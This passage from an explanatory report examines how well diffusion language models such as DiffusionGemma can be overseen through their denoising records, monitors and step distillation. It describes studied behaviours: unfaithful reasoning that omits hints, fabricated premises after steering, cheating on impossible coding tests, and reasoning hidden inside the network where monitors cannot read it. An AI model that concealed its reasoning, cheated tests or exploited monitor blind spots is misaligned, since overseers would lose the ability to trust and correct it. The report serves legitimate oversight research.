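The working may simply have been easier to fill in. A confidence rule fills in easy tokens first whether or not anything depends on them, as the forced left-to-right runs showed. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) also finds signs of this pattern, with harder refinements left to later steps. But the order in which tokens are committed matches their ease only loosely. When LLaDA restored Wikipedia text in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, 62.2% of the tokens committed in the first step were correct, compared with 30.9% of those committed midway and 49.3% of the last ones.

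Or the influence may have started earlier than the record shows. In DiffusionGemma, unaccepted working can affect the answer through the self-conditioning vectors, so the answer could even be accepted before the working that influenced it.

An experimenter has to change something and rerun the model to tell these explanations apart. The predictions below are for a run of the squares example in which the upper root is held at 27 instead of the correct 28. A count based on 27 would be 7.

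| Explanation | Planted after the working was accepted, in the tokens only | Planted from the first step, in tokens and vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The accepted working determined the answer | 7 | 7 |
| The working acted through the vectors | Probably 8 | 7 |
| The question determined both, or the working was just easier | 8 | 8 |

Even with this test, an unchanged answer would be ambiguous. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts an autoregressive model's reactions to an error planted in its reasoning into three types. If "buys 3 more apples" becomes "buys 7 more apples", so that the total goes from 8 to 12, the model may continue with the error and answer 12, ignore the change and answer 8, or correct the 7 to the 3 given in the problem and answer 8. A model that corrects the error was reading its reasoning, but it gives the same answer as one that ignored the change.

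### Experiments that changed the drafts

The forum study shows directly that an unaccepted prediction can affect other positions. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. Without intervention, it wrote G and J. They paused a run and raised the probability of H at the first position, keeping G the most likely letter. One step later, the prediction at the second position switched from J to K, which is three places after H. A log of top predictions would show G followed by K but would omit the H that explains the K.

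The effect may be limited to simple operations. Raising several letters at once raised their matching answers more often than expected by chance, but the effect was not significant when the task was to multiply a letter's number by three or take an absolute value.

They also looked for a case that arises without interference, and found one when they asked for a palindrome made of whole words. For the first few steps the draft read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all." Meanwhile, the probability of "All for one and one for all" rose from almost zero until that phrase replaced the first. When the researchers removed the second phrase's probability partway through, the switch didn't happen. Engels and colleagues had found no convincing evidence of two candidates with different meanings competing in the same canvas, but that happened here. A log that included the runner-up tokens would have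 shown the second phrase gaining probability before the switch.

Other experiments suggest that a typical early token has little influence on other positions. In the Wikipedia study, researchers remasked some of LLaDA's tokens partway through a run. The effect was largest in the middle of the run, but it was mostly limited to the remasked positions. The model was restoring encyclopedia text, which contains few long chains of reasoning, so this result may not apply to a maths solution.

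The most careful test for answers is in *Answer First, Reason Later*, which turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple choice and reserved a position for the answer letter. In one condition, the sampler couldn't fill that position until step 140 of about 280. In another, it had to wait equally long to fill a reasoning token that normally commits at about the same time as the answer.

| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
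|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream 7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Committing the answer early therefore did some harm, and delaying arbitrary tokens didn't produce the same gain. But the effect on LLaDA 8B was small. The delay turned 4.5% of its answers from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. For the other 94% or so, the early answer was as good as one chosen with half the canvas filled in.

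The reserved position also made the models answer unusually early, within the first 2% of the run for LLaDA 8B and the first 1% for Dream. In free-form maths, LLaDA committed its answers 23% of the way through and Dream 42%. The size of the effect could be quite different in ordinary text. The answer might also matter only because it is an influential token. Delaying an equally influential piece of reasoning would test that.

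None of this shows whether an early answer affects the reasoning written after it. An experimenter could test that by fixing a wrong answer at the start and reading the reasoning the model then writes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar test on autoregressive models, whose answers could often be read from their activations before they wrote any reasoning. When the researchers pushed those activations towards a wrong answer, the models changed their answers. Some made up false premises to support the new answer, and others wrote reasoning that didn't lead to it. The same experiment on a diffusion model needs no access to the activations, because the experimenter can place the answer on the canvas as an ordinary token.

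## How does the record compare with a left-to-right token stream?

Autoregressive models can also settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that had no effect on it. Whether a diffusion model is easier or harder to oversee depends on how its denoising record compares with an autoregressive model's token stream, including the stream's weaknesses. The table compares DiffusionGemma's record with the token stream of Gemma 4, the autoregressive model it is based on.

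| | Gemma 4's token stream | DiffusionGemma's denoising record |
|---|---|---|
| Is each entry final? | Yes | Only once the canvas is finished |
| Which way can influence run? | From left to right | From each step to the next, in either direction across the canvas |
| Are rejected alternatives visible? | Only if the operator logs probabilities | Yes, as withdrawn tokens and in logged probabilities |
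| How much computation is hidden between readable entries? | One pass | One pass if the log captures what the vectors carry, up to 48 if not |
| What does a monitor have to read? | Every position once | Every position once per step |

In a denoising record, each step can affect only later steps, but that influence can run in either direction across the text. A token at position 200 in step 4 can affect position 10 in step 5, and the record alone doesn't show whether it did. In a left-to-right token stream, each token can affect only the tokens after it, and the text so far determines the model's state, so an investigator can cut the text off at any token and sample other continuations from there.

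The two records also contain different kinds of rejected alternatives. An autoregressive model computes a probability for every token it doesn't pick, so a log can include the runners-up, which are words the model might have written. A withdrawn token in a denoising record was in the sequence for a while, and the network had it as input.

### What the token stream leaves out

Even when the direction of influence is known, the written reasoning may not have led to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a misleading hint is added to the prompt and the model changes its answer to match. Its written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. The paper describes this as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the reasoning. A reader can't tell from the token stream what decided the answer, even though every token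 is final and in order.

A monitor that sees only the answers misses more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) finds that open-weight reasoning models acknowledge such hints more often in their thinking than in their answers.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. Researchers have to probe an autoregressive model's activations, or interrupt it and ask, to find such an early answer. In DiffusionGemma, the answer can appear in the drafts as an ordinary token, which is probably the record's clearest advantage over a left-to-right stream.

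The same paper cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. How much a model needs it depends partly on how much it can work out without writing anything down.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose measuring this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that a model can carry out between one readable point and the next. They break the network's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers, and operations that can run at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but four of them can run at once, then two, then one, so the depth is three.

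Written out, the definition is

$$\text{opaque serial depth}=\max_{u}\;\min_{C}\;\max_{P\in C}\;|P|.$$

Here $u$ is a readable point, such as a written token. $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $u$ from the readable points before it, and $|P|$ is the number of operations along a path $P$ through that circuit. Taking the minimum over circuits keeps the result from depending on how the network was programmed. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, so researchers measure a known circuit and report an upper bound.

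For DiffusionGemma, the limit depends on whether the drafts and vectors passed between steps count as readable. Engels and colleagues calculated it both ways for a text of 256,000 tokens. The two rows marked as estimates assume that each denoising step adds the same amount, which is 12,435 according to the published figures.

| Model | Upper limit | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
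| DiffusionGemma, readable between steps | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable, 12 steps (estimate) | about 160,000 | 7.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable, 16 steps (estimate) | about 210,000 | 9.9 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The 28.6 figure is the worst case, because the sampler usually stops after 12 to 16 steps. A canvas would still typically involve eight to ten times as much hidden sequential computation as one of Gemma 4's tokens.

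These ratios are rough. The tool that produced them also counts a sorting operation that both models use only for efficiency. This is probably why the larger Gemma 4 31B, which has no such sorting, gets a lower limit of 13,750. For the earlier Gemma 3 models, the tool's results were about 28% higher than careful hand calculations.

Depth also measures how much hidden computation a model could do, and more depth doesn't always make a model harder to monitor. Looped language models add hidden computation by running the same layers several times before writing each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that more loops can make a model harder to monitor on specific tasks under stress tests, such as those that call for concealment. But under standard conditions, one looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, had an average monitorability score of 81%, compared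 with 67% to 77% for the ordinary models. The models also differ in training and ability, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping.

### Reading the vectors as tokens

The lower figure of 1.1 holds only if a person can read what the model passes between steps. The draft tokens are ordinary text, but the self-conditioning vectors may not be readable because they blend the vectors of many possible tokens.

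Engels and colleagues tested how much of that blend the model needs. At every position and every step, they kept either the eight most likely tokens or only those with a probability above 3%, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the network gives "safe" 60%, "now" 25%, "old" 2%, and thousands of other tokens the remaining 13%. Under the 3% rule, "safe" and "now" keep their shares, and the other 15% is spread evenly over all the other tokens, so it carries no information about the text.

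Neither restriction lowered the model's scores on coding, competition maths or difficult science questions, though stricter limits tended to. DiffusionGemma can therefore do these tasks with a handful of candidate tokens per position, which a log can store.

The next step was to find out what the candidates were. Engels and colleagues ran 800 prompts from real conversations for the full 48 steps and compared each candidate with the finished text. A candidate counted as explained if it met any of these conditions:

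- It matched the final token at its position.
- It matched a final token up to ten positions away.
- It was similar to one of those tokens, meaning among the 50 closest to it in the vocabulary of a related model.

Under the 3% rule, more than 85% of candidates counted as explained, even in the first steps. Under the top-eight rule, a much smaller share did, especially late in a run, when the network puts nearly all its probability on one token and the other seven are more or less arbitrary. The researchers couldn't rule out that those seven carry hidden reasoning.

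The 85% shows that the candidates are mostly readable, but it doesn't make them redundant. The similarity test is loose, and the changes that matter most to an overseer could pass it. In the question about square numbers, the draft answer changed from 9 to 8. These digits are probably close neighbours in the vocabulary, so the wrong first answer would count as "similar to final". The digit 3 that DiffusionGemma later replaced with "Gold" might also count as explained, because there were other digits nearby.

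The experiment also kept the exact probabilities of the surviving tokens, so it doesn't establish that the words alone are enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which researchers paraphrase a model's intermediate text and check whether performance drops. If it does, the model may be relying on something other than the meaning a human would take from the words. For DiffusionGemma, an experimenter could also round the probabilities.

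The August 2026 forum study went further and kept only the most likely token. The model did badly at first, often because it got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. The researchers then doubled the maximum number of steps to 96, raised the temperature range to between 1.0 and 0.5, and cut the entropy bound from 0.1 to 0.02. With these settings the loops mostly disappeared and performance recovered, so the original sampler settings had caused much of the poor performance.

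The exceptions were the letter-shifting and palindrome tasks, where runner-up tokens affected the result. Even in those tasks, the vectors held only a mixture of ordinary words or letters, so an overseer could read them from a log that keeps several candidates per position.

This readability comes partly from DiffusionGemma's design, in which a fixed formula builds each vector from token vectors. Other models reason in vectors that aren't tied to words in this way. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) notes that these models lose the directly readable trace, and that one maths-specific method only partly recovers their intermediate results.

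Training is the other reason to expect readable drafts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers typically train a diffusion model to turn noisy text into human text in a single step, which pushes every intermediate output towards natural language. They warn that the argument fails if training runs several steps before it scores the output, because the drafts could then store information for later steps in a form people can't read. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the model's second training stage used reinforcement learning and taught it to finish in fewer steps. This makes the argument weaker for DiffusionGemma than for a model with only the first stage.

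### The monitoring tests against Gemma 4

Readable intermediate states are useful only if a monitor can learn something from them. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests, built at OpenAI, to measure this. The measure depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a model that reasons honestly in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that doesn't understand French.

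The tests come in three types:

1. *Intervention.* The researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor then has to recognise the influence.
2. *Process.* The model solves a problem that has only a few known solutions, each relying on particular theorems. The monitor has to find evidence of one of them.
3. *Outcome.* The model's behaviour gives away a fact about what it did. If the tests for an impossible coding task pass, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to notice.

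The score is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of other cases that it does not flag. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25. The process tests have no reliable negative cases, so the second factor is 1 for those tests.

Intervention tests need to adjust for cases where a model picks the hinted answer by luck. If a model chooses that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it, the hint must account for at least 60 of every 85 answers that match it, or about 71%. A monitor therefore receives the maximum score if it flags 71% of those answers.

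Engels and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 through the 12 datasets that OpenAI had made public, and gave the monitor each model's written reasoning and answer. The two models were similarly monitorable. But the comparison covers only half of the datasets:

| Type | Compared | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Hints on two sets of science and maths questions; encoded hints on one of them; a user who thinks the author of an anecdote is in the wrong | Hints on competition maths; demographic details in a user's stored memories; a user who wrote the anecdote; a user who thinks its author is in the right; a threat of deletion for showing dangerous knowledge |
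| Process | Theorems in maths; theorems in physics | None |
| Outcome | None | A question about a chart that is missing |

The researchers left out the five intervention sets because at least one of the models didn't react enough to the change in the prompt. They dropped the chart test because DiffusionGemma never lied about having seen the chart, so a monitor had no lies to detect. The omitted sets include the only two that involve deliberate underperformance or lying, so the result covers sensitivity to hints and opinions and the use of theorems, but not deception.

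DiffusionGemma also wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on every test. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so this probably put DiffusionGemma at a disadvantage. Engels and colleagues couldn't correct for it because developers can't set how long either model thinks.

The biggest limitation for an overseer interested in the record is that the monitor was given only DiffusionGemma's finished text, which spanned many canvases, and not the record itself. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that DiffusionGemma could be much harder to monitor when all its reasoning fits in one canvas, and they suggest new tests with fewer than 256 tokens of reasoning.

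### Readable drafts, unclear process

Engels and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency. A model has variable transparency if we can understand snapshots of its computation, and algorithmic transparency if we can use those snapshots to work out how it reached its output. The experiments with restricted vectors concern only variable transparency.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose draft reads "The answer is 8" at one step and "The answer is 7" at the next. Both drafts are readable, and a reader can conclude that the model's best guess changed, but finding out why would take more work. Readable text in an ordinary chain of thought is often also an explanation, because the model imitates the way people write out their reasoning. Successive drafts have no similar tendency to explain why one differs from the last.

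In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma and Why It Matters* (2026), a post about their study, Engels and colleagues still consider DiffusionGemma less algorithmically transparent than corresponding autoregressive models. Their main reason is that all the tokens in a canvas develop together, so the end of a canvas can help determine its beginning. They base this judgement on case studies and the architecture, since nobody has a score for algorithmic transparency comparable to the one for monitorability. The assessment is fairly candid, given that Google DeepMind produced both the model and the study.

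The hint experiments somewhat weaken the contrast, because an autoregressive model's stream can look like a complete explanation and still omit what decided the answer. Readers are at least less likely to mistake DiffusionGemma's drafts for an explanation.

How much the difference matters depends on what an overseer is looking for. Readable drafts are enough to spot a suspicious switch, such as one from Canberra to Sydney, but to decide whether a loan refusal followed from the applicant's income or their name, the overseer needs to know how the model reached it. Engels and colleagues list automating descriptions of this process as an open problem. A program could then report, for instance, that the model wrote a 3 and then replaced it with "Gold".

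### Would the drafts help a monitor?

Engels and colleagues suggest giving a monitor the most likely intermediate tokens along with the final text. They think this could make diffusion models more monitorable than similar autoregressive models. The idea is plausible because the intermediate tokens sometimes include early answers and working that the final text omits, but nobody appears to have published a direct test by early December 2026.

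The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared last-step probes with probes that average over all steps. On ToxicChat, averaging raised scores by 1.0 to 1.7 points on all four LLaDA models, about as much as most of the scores varied between repeated runs. For probes trained on WildGuardMix, averaging added 4.0 points on one model and 1.3 on another in tests on ToxicChat, but it did not help in tests on OpenAI-Moderation. Because the probes read hidden activations, the results only weakly support the idea that draft tokens would help a monitor.

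A direct test could run a monitor on Guan and colleagues' datasets with and without the drafts. False alarms would be the main risk. Suppose the monitor without the drafts catches 60% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the others, for a score of 0.59. If the drafts raise those figures to 70% and 20%, the score falls to 0.56, even though the monitor catches more real cases.

The process tests wouldn't reveal this problem because they don't penalize false alarms. A draft might contain the names of three theorems for a step or two, and a monitor could count any of them as evidence of the solution. Guan and colleagues wrote some negative cases by hand to check that their monitors weren't too lenient, and a test with drafts would need many more.

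The choice of tokens to show the monitor matters too. To keep the input short, Engels and colleagues suggest optionally filtering out duplicates and tokens similar to the final ones. This would remove a lot of clutter but could also remove the 9 that came before the 8, or "Canberra" if it counts as similar to "Sydney". A safer filter might drop only exact matches and small shifts in position.

Reading the drafts also costs money that an overseer could spend in other ways. Guan and colleagues substantially improved monitorability in many of their tests by asking a model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning in the model's replies. They also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, though it costs more to run. A fair comparison would therefore give the overseer of the autoregressive model the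 same extra budget.

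## What is left of the record when text is written in very few steps?

A denoising record with fewer steps takes less work to read but contains less information. Developers have a strong reason to cut steps because each one requires a full pass through the network. They can make the sampler accept more tokens per step, or retrain the network to produce in a few steps what used to take many (few-step distillation).

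### Accepting more tokens per step

An operator can speed up the sampler without changing the network. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *dParallel* with LLaDA 8B on GSM8K. Committing one token per step took 256 steps and solved 75.7% of the problems. Committing a fixed four tokens per step took 64 steps but solved only 68.6%. A confidence threshold again kept almost all of the accuracy, solving 75.5% in an average of 72 steps.

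Reducing the number of steps much further is hard, because LLaDA's confidence spreads only a few positions at a time from the text already in place. A faster sampler has to commit tokens while their confidence is still low.

If a model is run in fewer steps without retraining, its weights stay the same. An overseer who finds a fast run suspicious can then rerun the prompt slowly and get a longer record from the same network, although the text may differ. After distillation, even a slow run records only how the retrained network works.

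### Training a network to skip steps

Deschenaux and Gulcehre (2024), in *Beyond Autoregression*, introduced an early distillation method for masked diffusion, Self-Distillation Through Time (SDTT). One round works as follows:

1. Copy the trained model. The original is the teacher and the copy is the student.
2. Take a real text and mask part of it.
3. Let the teacher run two steps. Each time it fills a mask, save the probabilities it gave for that position. For masks that are still empty at the end, save its latest probabilities.
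4. Train the student to produce all the saved probabilities in one pass, starting from the original masked text.

Suppose the text has four gaps. The teacher fills two in its first step and one more in its second, so it has the first two words as input when it predicts the third. The student doesn't have those words, so it has to predict what the teacher would output with them in place.

After each round of distillation, the student needs half as many steps and becomes the next teacher. Seven rounds cut the number of steps from 1,024 to 8, so each step of the last student replaces 128 of the original steps. Deschenaux and Gulcehre also tried training a single model to take gradually larger steps, but the training became unstable. At 32 steps, the distilled model's text had lower perplexity than the original's at 1,024, and its samples were only slightly less varied. Perplexity alone is a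 weak test because repetitive text can score well on it, as *Beyond Single Tokens* points out.

The dParallel method works on confidence directly. Chen and colleagues had LLaDA write its own training answers and threw out the wrong ones, which left about 92,000. From each answer they pick one block of 32 tokens, mask about half of it and everything to its right, and train a copy of LLaDA with the loss

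$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{certainty}}.$$

The consistency term is the usual penalty for giving the correct token a low probability. The certainty term is the average entropy at positions where the model's top prediction is already correct, and $\beta$ sets its weight. This second term only makes the model more confident in tokens it already predicts correctly.

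The distilled LLaDA solved 76.1% of the GSM8K problems in 30 steps. On the Python exercises in MBPP, the number of steps fell from 256 to 24 with no loss of accuracy.

A delay in the log is not necessarily evidence that the model was still working out a word. Suppose the original model gives the right word a probability of 60% on the first pass, and the sampler waits five steps until the neighbouring words push that probability over the threshold. After training to write in fewer steps, the model gives the same word 95% immediately. The five-step delay disappears from the log, although the original model's best guess was the same throughout it.

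Chen and colleagues give one example of the change. The original LLaDA took ten steps to write the opening clause of its solution to a problem about how many kilometres a runner can cover in eight hours, and the distilled model took two. Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of complete records before and after distillation. It would take little work or compute, since the dParallel code is public and the training takes ten hours on eight fairly modest graphics processors.

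Newer methods also use fewer steps. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the teacher's denoising trajectories as its training signal, and *IDLM* (2026) reports cutting the number of steps by a factor of 4 to 64.

### DiffusionGemma's joint training stage

DiffusionGemma's first training stage taught it to denoise. The resulting model kept improving with up to 192 steps per canvas, but its quality collapsed when it had only a few. The second stage, which the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* calls sampler distillation and reinforcement learning, was meant to fix this and improve the answers at the same time. It repeats a cycle:

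1. The current model acts as its own teacher. It answers prompts on maths, coding, instruction-following and general helpfulness, with a high limit on steps and a temperature that falls only mildly.
2. A reward measures how good the answers are.
3. One update pushes the model towards high-reward answers and trains it to reach them in fewer steps.
4. The updated model produces the next set of answers.

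The report gives no formula for the loss, so outsiders can't tell how heavily it weighs speed against reward.

Training lowers the model's entropy, and the stopping rule ends a canvas once the predictions are confident and settled, so the teacher's runs get shorter. The model then learns from these shorter runs, which shortens later runs further. Google DeepMind's team calls this an implicit curriculum. The curriculum kept making the model faster after the reward had levelled off, so for part of the training the record shrank with no gain in measured quality.

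The second stage raised the average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, by 10 points. It also raised the number of tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20, so DiffusionGemma averages about 12 of its 48 permitted steps. Answers became almost half as long. Together, these changes leave roughly an eighth as many drafts per answer as before.

A run can also be short because the model got stuck repeating tokens, which triggers the stopping rule too. The first-stage model often fell into such loops at the 48-step limit. On one physics question, it derived the correct formula and checked it several times, then wrote closing brackets until it ran out of tokens, without ever giving an answer. The second stage removed most of these loops, probably in part because an answer lost in a loop earns little reward. The released model still occasionally repeats phrases such as "the the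 the", which the team attributes to the small number of steps. An overseer who treats few steps as a sign of an easy task should check for repetition first.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also change the length of the record. Fine-tuning DiffusionGemma on Sudoku cut the average from 41 steps to 11 and raised accuracy from zero to 84%. On biomedical questions that call for a long explanation, fine-tuning raised the average from 18 steps to 32. Anyone who compares a run's step count with the model's usual count will have to measure the usual count again after each round of training.

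The shortest records come from text that has a fixed format or mostly copies the prompt. DiffusionGemma took only two or three steps to extract data into JSON and to fix a bug in a Python program. The stopping rule compares two successive predictions, so every run takes at least two passes. If a run stops after two, its top predictions were the same in both, and its log shows no development. Tool calls and small code edits probably often leave logs like this, and they include some of the actions that overseers most want to check.

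### How much the order can convey

Simple counting gives an upper limit on what commitment order can tell a reader. If a sampler commits $n$ tokens in $K$ batches of known sizes $m_1,\dots,m_K$, and no token changes afterwards, the number of possible orders is $n!$ divided by the number of ways to shuffle tokens within batches. In bits, the limit is

$$\log_2\frac{n!}{m_1!\,m_2!\cdots m_K!}.$$

Four tokens committed one at a time can follow 24 orders, or 4.6 bits. In two batches of two there are only 6 orders (2.6 bits), and in one batch there is only 1 (0 bits). For a full canvas of 256 tokens, with batches as equal as possible, the limits are:

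| Batches | Limit (bits) | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,684 | 6.6 |
| 48 | 1,311 | 5.1 |
| 12 | 881 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 500 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 252 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At DiffusionGemma's average of 12 steps, the commitment order can carry about half as much information as it could with one token per step. Below 12 steps, each halving of the step count removes roughly another bit per token.

Unequal batches lower the limit. If a sampler accepts 200 tokens in one step and the other 56 one by one, the run takes 57 steps, but the limit is only 439 bits. Blocks also lower the limit because their order is fixed. With blocks of 32 tokens, the limit is 941 bits even at one token per step.

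Short answers leave very little record of commitment order. Asaria and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma averaged 3.3 acceptance calls for short factual answers and 17.1 for open-ended ones. If a 19-token answer is accepted in three batches of similar size, the order of acceptance can hold at most about 25 bits of information.

These figures are the most information the order could carry, and the actual amount can be far smaller. A sampler that always works from left to right produces a predictable order, which carries no information. When a sampler picks positions at random, the order uses the full 1,684 bits, but they are all noise. The calculation also leaves out revisions, draft tokens and probabilities, which may be more informative to an overseer than the order.

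### What stops text from collapsing into one step

If fewer steps are cheaper, developers might be expected to go all the way to one. The obstacle is the dependence between tokens that the sampler draws together. Zhong and colleagues express it as the total correlation of a group of tokens $Y$, given the text $X$ already in place:

$$C(Y\mid X)=\sum_{i}H(y_i\mid X)-H(Y\mid X).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, and $C$ is the total correlation, which DiffusionGemma's 0.1-nat cap is meant to keep small. In the example with two American cities, each position is an even choice between two words, so its entropy is 1 bit. The pair is an even choice between "New York" and "Los Angeles", so its entropy is also 1 bit. The total correlation is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If a model draws the two words independently, its distribution will have a KL divergence of at least 1 bit from the true one, however well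 it has learned the probabilities. Drawing them in two steps avoids this error.

Formulaic text has a total correlation near zero. For example, the first line of a loop in a program already determines the line break and indentation that follow, so sampling them in the same step does no harm.

A distilled model can also avoid "New Angeles" by always answering "New York". The total correlation of its output is then zero, and a benchmark that accepts either city won't detect the missing variety. *Beyond Single Tokens* suggests that distillation probably does push models somewhat towards good samples and away from covering all the possibilities. *Trajectory as the Teacher* (2026) notes that one recent method uses a training loss that encourages this. The SDTT samples stayed nearly as varied as before, so the effect need not be large. Where it does occur, the log loses steps and also runner-up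 tokens, which an overseer would read to see which alternatives the model considered.

Total correlation limits how many tokens a model can safely commit at once when several answers are possible, but not when it only has to calculate one. The product of two long numbers is hard to calculate, but the question determines every digit, so the digits have a true total correlation of zero. A strong enough network could commit them all on the first pass without any mismatch. Today's networks can't multiply that fast, so they remain unsure of the digits and spread the work over several steps. This limit will weaken as networks get better at computing within a pass, but the limit on committing tokens together when several answers are possible will remain.

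### Choosing tokens as a set

Most samplers judge each position separately. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SetCommit*, choose the whole batch together and need no retraining. Their method gives each pair of open positions a risk score:

$$a_{ij}=d\,e^{-|i-j|/\tau}\,u_i\,u_j.$$

Here $d$ is the share of the block that is still masked, $u_i$ is the entropy at position $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is a distance (not Kendall's τ). With half the block masked, an entropy of 0.4 at both positions, and $\tau = 4$, the risk is 0.062 for adjacent positions and 0.007 for positions ten apart.

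The sampler builds its batch one position at a time. It takes each position's margin, the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens, and subtracts the risk the position shares with those already chosen, up to a cap. It must also keep a set share of the positions that a plain confidence rule would have picked.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an invented sentence, "The plants grew because they received no water for several weeks". A confidence rule that fills four positions picks "plants", "water", "because" and "grew" (0.71). SetCommit leaves "grew" open and picks "no" (0.68) instead. With "no" and "water" in place, the next pass predicts "died" with a probability of 0.99. The choice was close, with "no" scoring 0.4982 and "grew" 0.4978.

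In an experiment that supports the general idea, researchers took unfinished GSM8K answers and filled in the same number of positions, chosen in different ways, then let each run continue under the same rules. Choosing spread-out positions gave 4.3 points more accuracy than choosing the most confident ones, which tend to be close together. The gain was 10.4 points early in the run and about zero halfway through.

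With 32 passes, SetCommit raised the scores of LLaDA and Dream by 4.9 to 7.4 points. On HumanEval, LLaDA reached 39.0% in 48 passes instead of 96.

A late commitment no longer reliably indicates low confidence. The sampler deferred "grew", even though it had a higher probability than "no", because of its position and the other words in the batch. The risk score doesn't measure whether two words depend on each other, so the sampler may also defer a word because of an unrelated neighbour. To explain the order, a log must include the margins, the entropies and the settings, some of which change during the run.

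Withdrawals are more informative under SetCommit than under random remasking, because SetCommit reopens a token only if it has dropped out of the network's top few predictions and another token is clearly more probable. For each token it withdraws, SetCommit commits an extra one elsewhere to stay on schedule, so it commits some tokens early only because it withdrew others.

### Has the reasoning gone, or moved inside the network?

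When a distilled model reaches the same answer with fewer drafts, the missing drafts may have been unnecessary, as with the delayed word in the dParallel example. The model may also have learned a shortcut to the answer, or it may now do in one pass the work it used to spread over several.

In an example from DiffusionGemma's technical report, the prompt asks for 20 binary digits in which each new digit depends on the two before it. DiffusionGemma finished in 7 steps, so it must have settled several dependent digits in some passes. When the digits depended only on a string given in the prompt, it needed 4 steps. But the rule repeats the pattern 0 1 1, so the model could have continued the pattern without calculating each digit. A rule without a short cycle would be a better test.

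Lu, Zhu and Clark (2026) provide indirect evidence from a larger experiment in *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*. They trained DiffusionGemma further, first to imitate three specialised teachers and then to earn rewards for correct results. This distillation is meant to transfer skills, not to reduce the number of steps. After the training, accuracy on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell by 0.71 points with written reasoning and rose by 13.21 points without it.

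That fits the idea that the network now does more without writing it down. The model may also have become better at answering in the required format. This probably can't explain the whole gain, since the researchers discarded any result in which fewer than 90% of the outputs were readable. They didn't examine denoising records, and a direct answer can still take several steps.

Scores at different step counts suggest that some tasks still need the steps. After the imitation stage, the model solved 73.4% of maths problems with 48 steps and 60.2% with 8. On tool calls, the model trained with rewards scored 89.1% with 48 steps and 86.5% with 8. The drop in maths could come from missing intermediate work or from more mismatches between tokens drawn at the same time, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

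To find out what happened to a particular step, researchers could start with a case where an intermediate result appears in the original model's drafts but not in the distilled model's. DiffusionGemma's number puzzle, where a 3 appears and later becomes "Gold", would be suitable.

| Finding | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| The original model also gets the later terms right when the 3 never appears in its drafts or vectors | The draft was unnecessary |
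| The distilled model succeeds on familiar sequences and fails on new ones | It learned a shortcut |
| The distilled model's activations contain the value 3 on the first pass, and changing that value changes the later terms | The step moved inside the network |

A broader test would allow one pass per canvas on problems with increasingly long chains of dependent operations. If the distilled model handles longer chains than the original, on problems unlike those in its training, it is doing more computation in each pass. Engels and colleagues list a related open question: whether DiffusionGemma does much better than autoregressive models on such problems when neither writes out its reasoning.

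Only a limited amount of computation can move inside a single pass. Distillation doesn't change the number of layers, so the longest chain of operations in one pass stays at about 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. A model that finished each canvas in one pass would leave no drafts to read, but it would also have no drafts or vectors to carry results from one pass to the next. On a task too long for a single pass, it would have to write its intermediate results into the finished text, as an autoregressive model does.

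## Which sampler and logging choices hide or expose the record?

An operator can alter most of a denoising record without changing the model's weights. The sampler's settings affect the number of steps and how often tokens change, and safety filters can also alter the record. The software that runs the model determines how much of the record is visible. DiffusionGemma is the easiest case to examine because its sampler code is public.

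### Temperature and the entropy bound

A higher temperature spreads the network's probabilities more evenly, so the sampler accepts fewer positions per step and draws less likely tokens more often. This makes the log longer, with more alternatives and more stray words.

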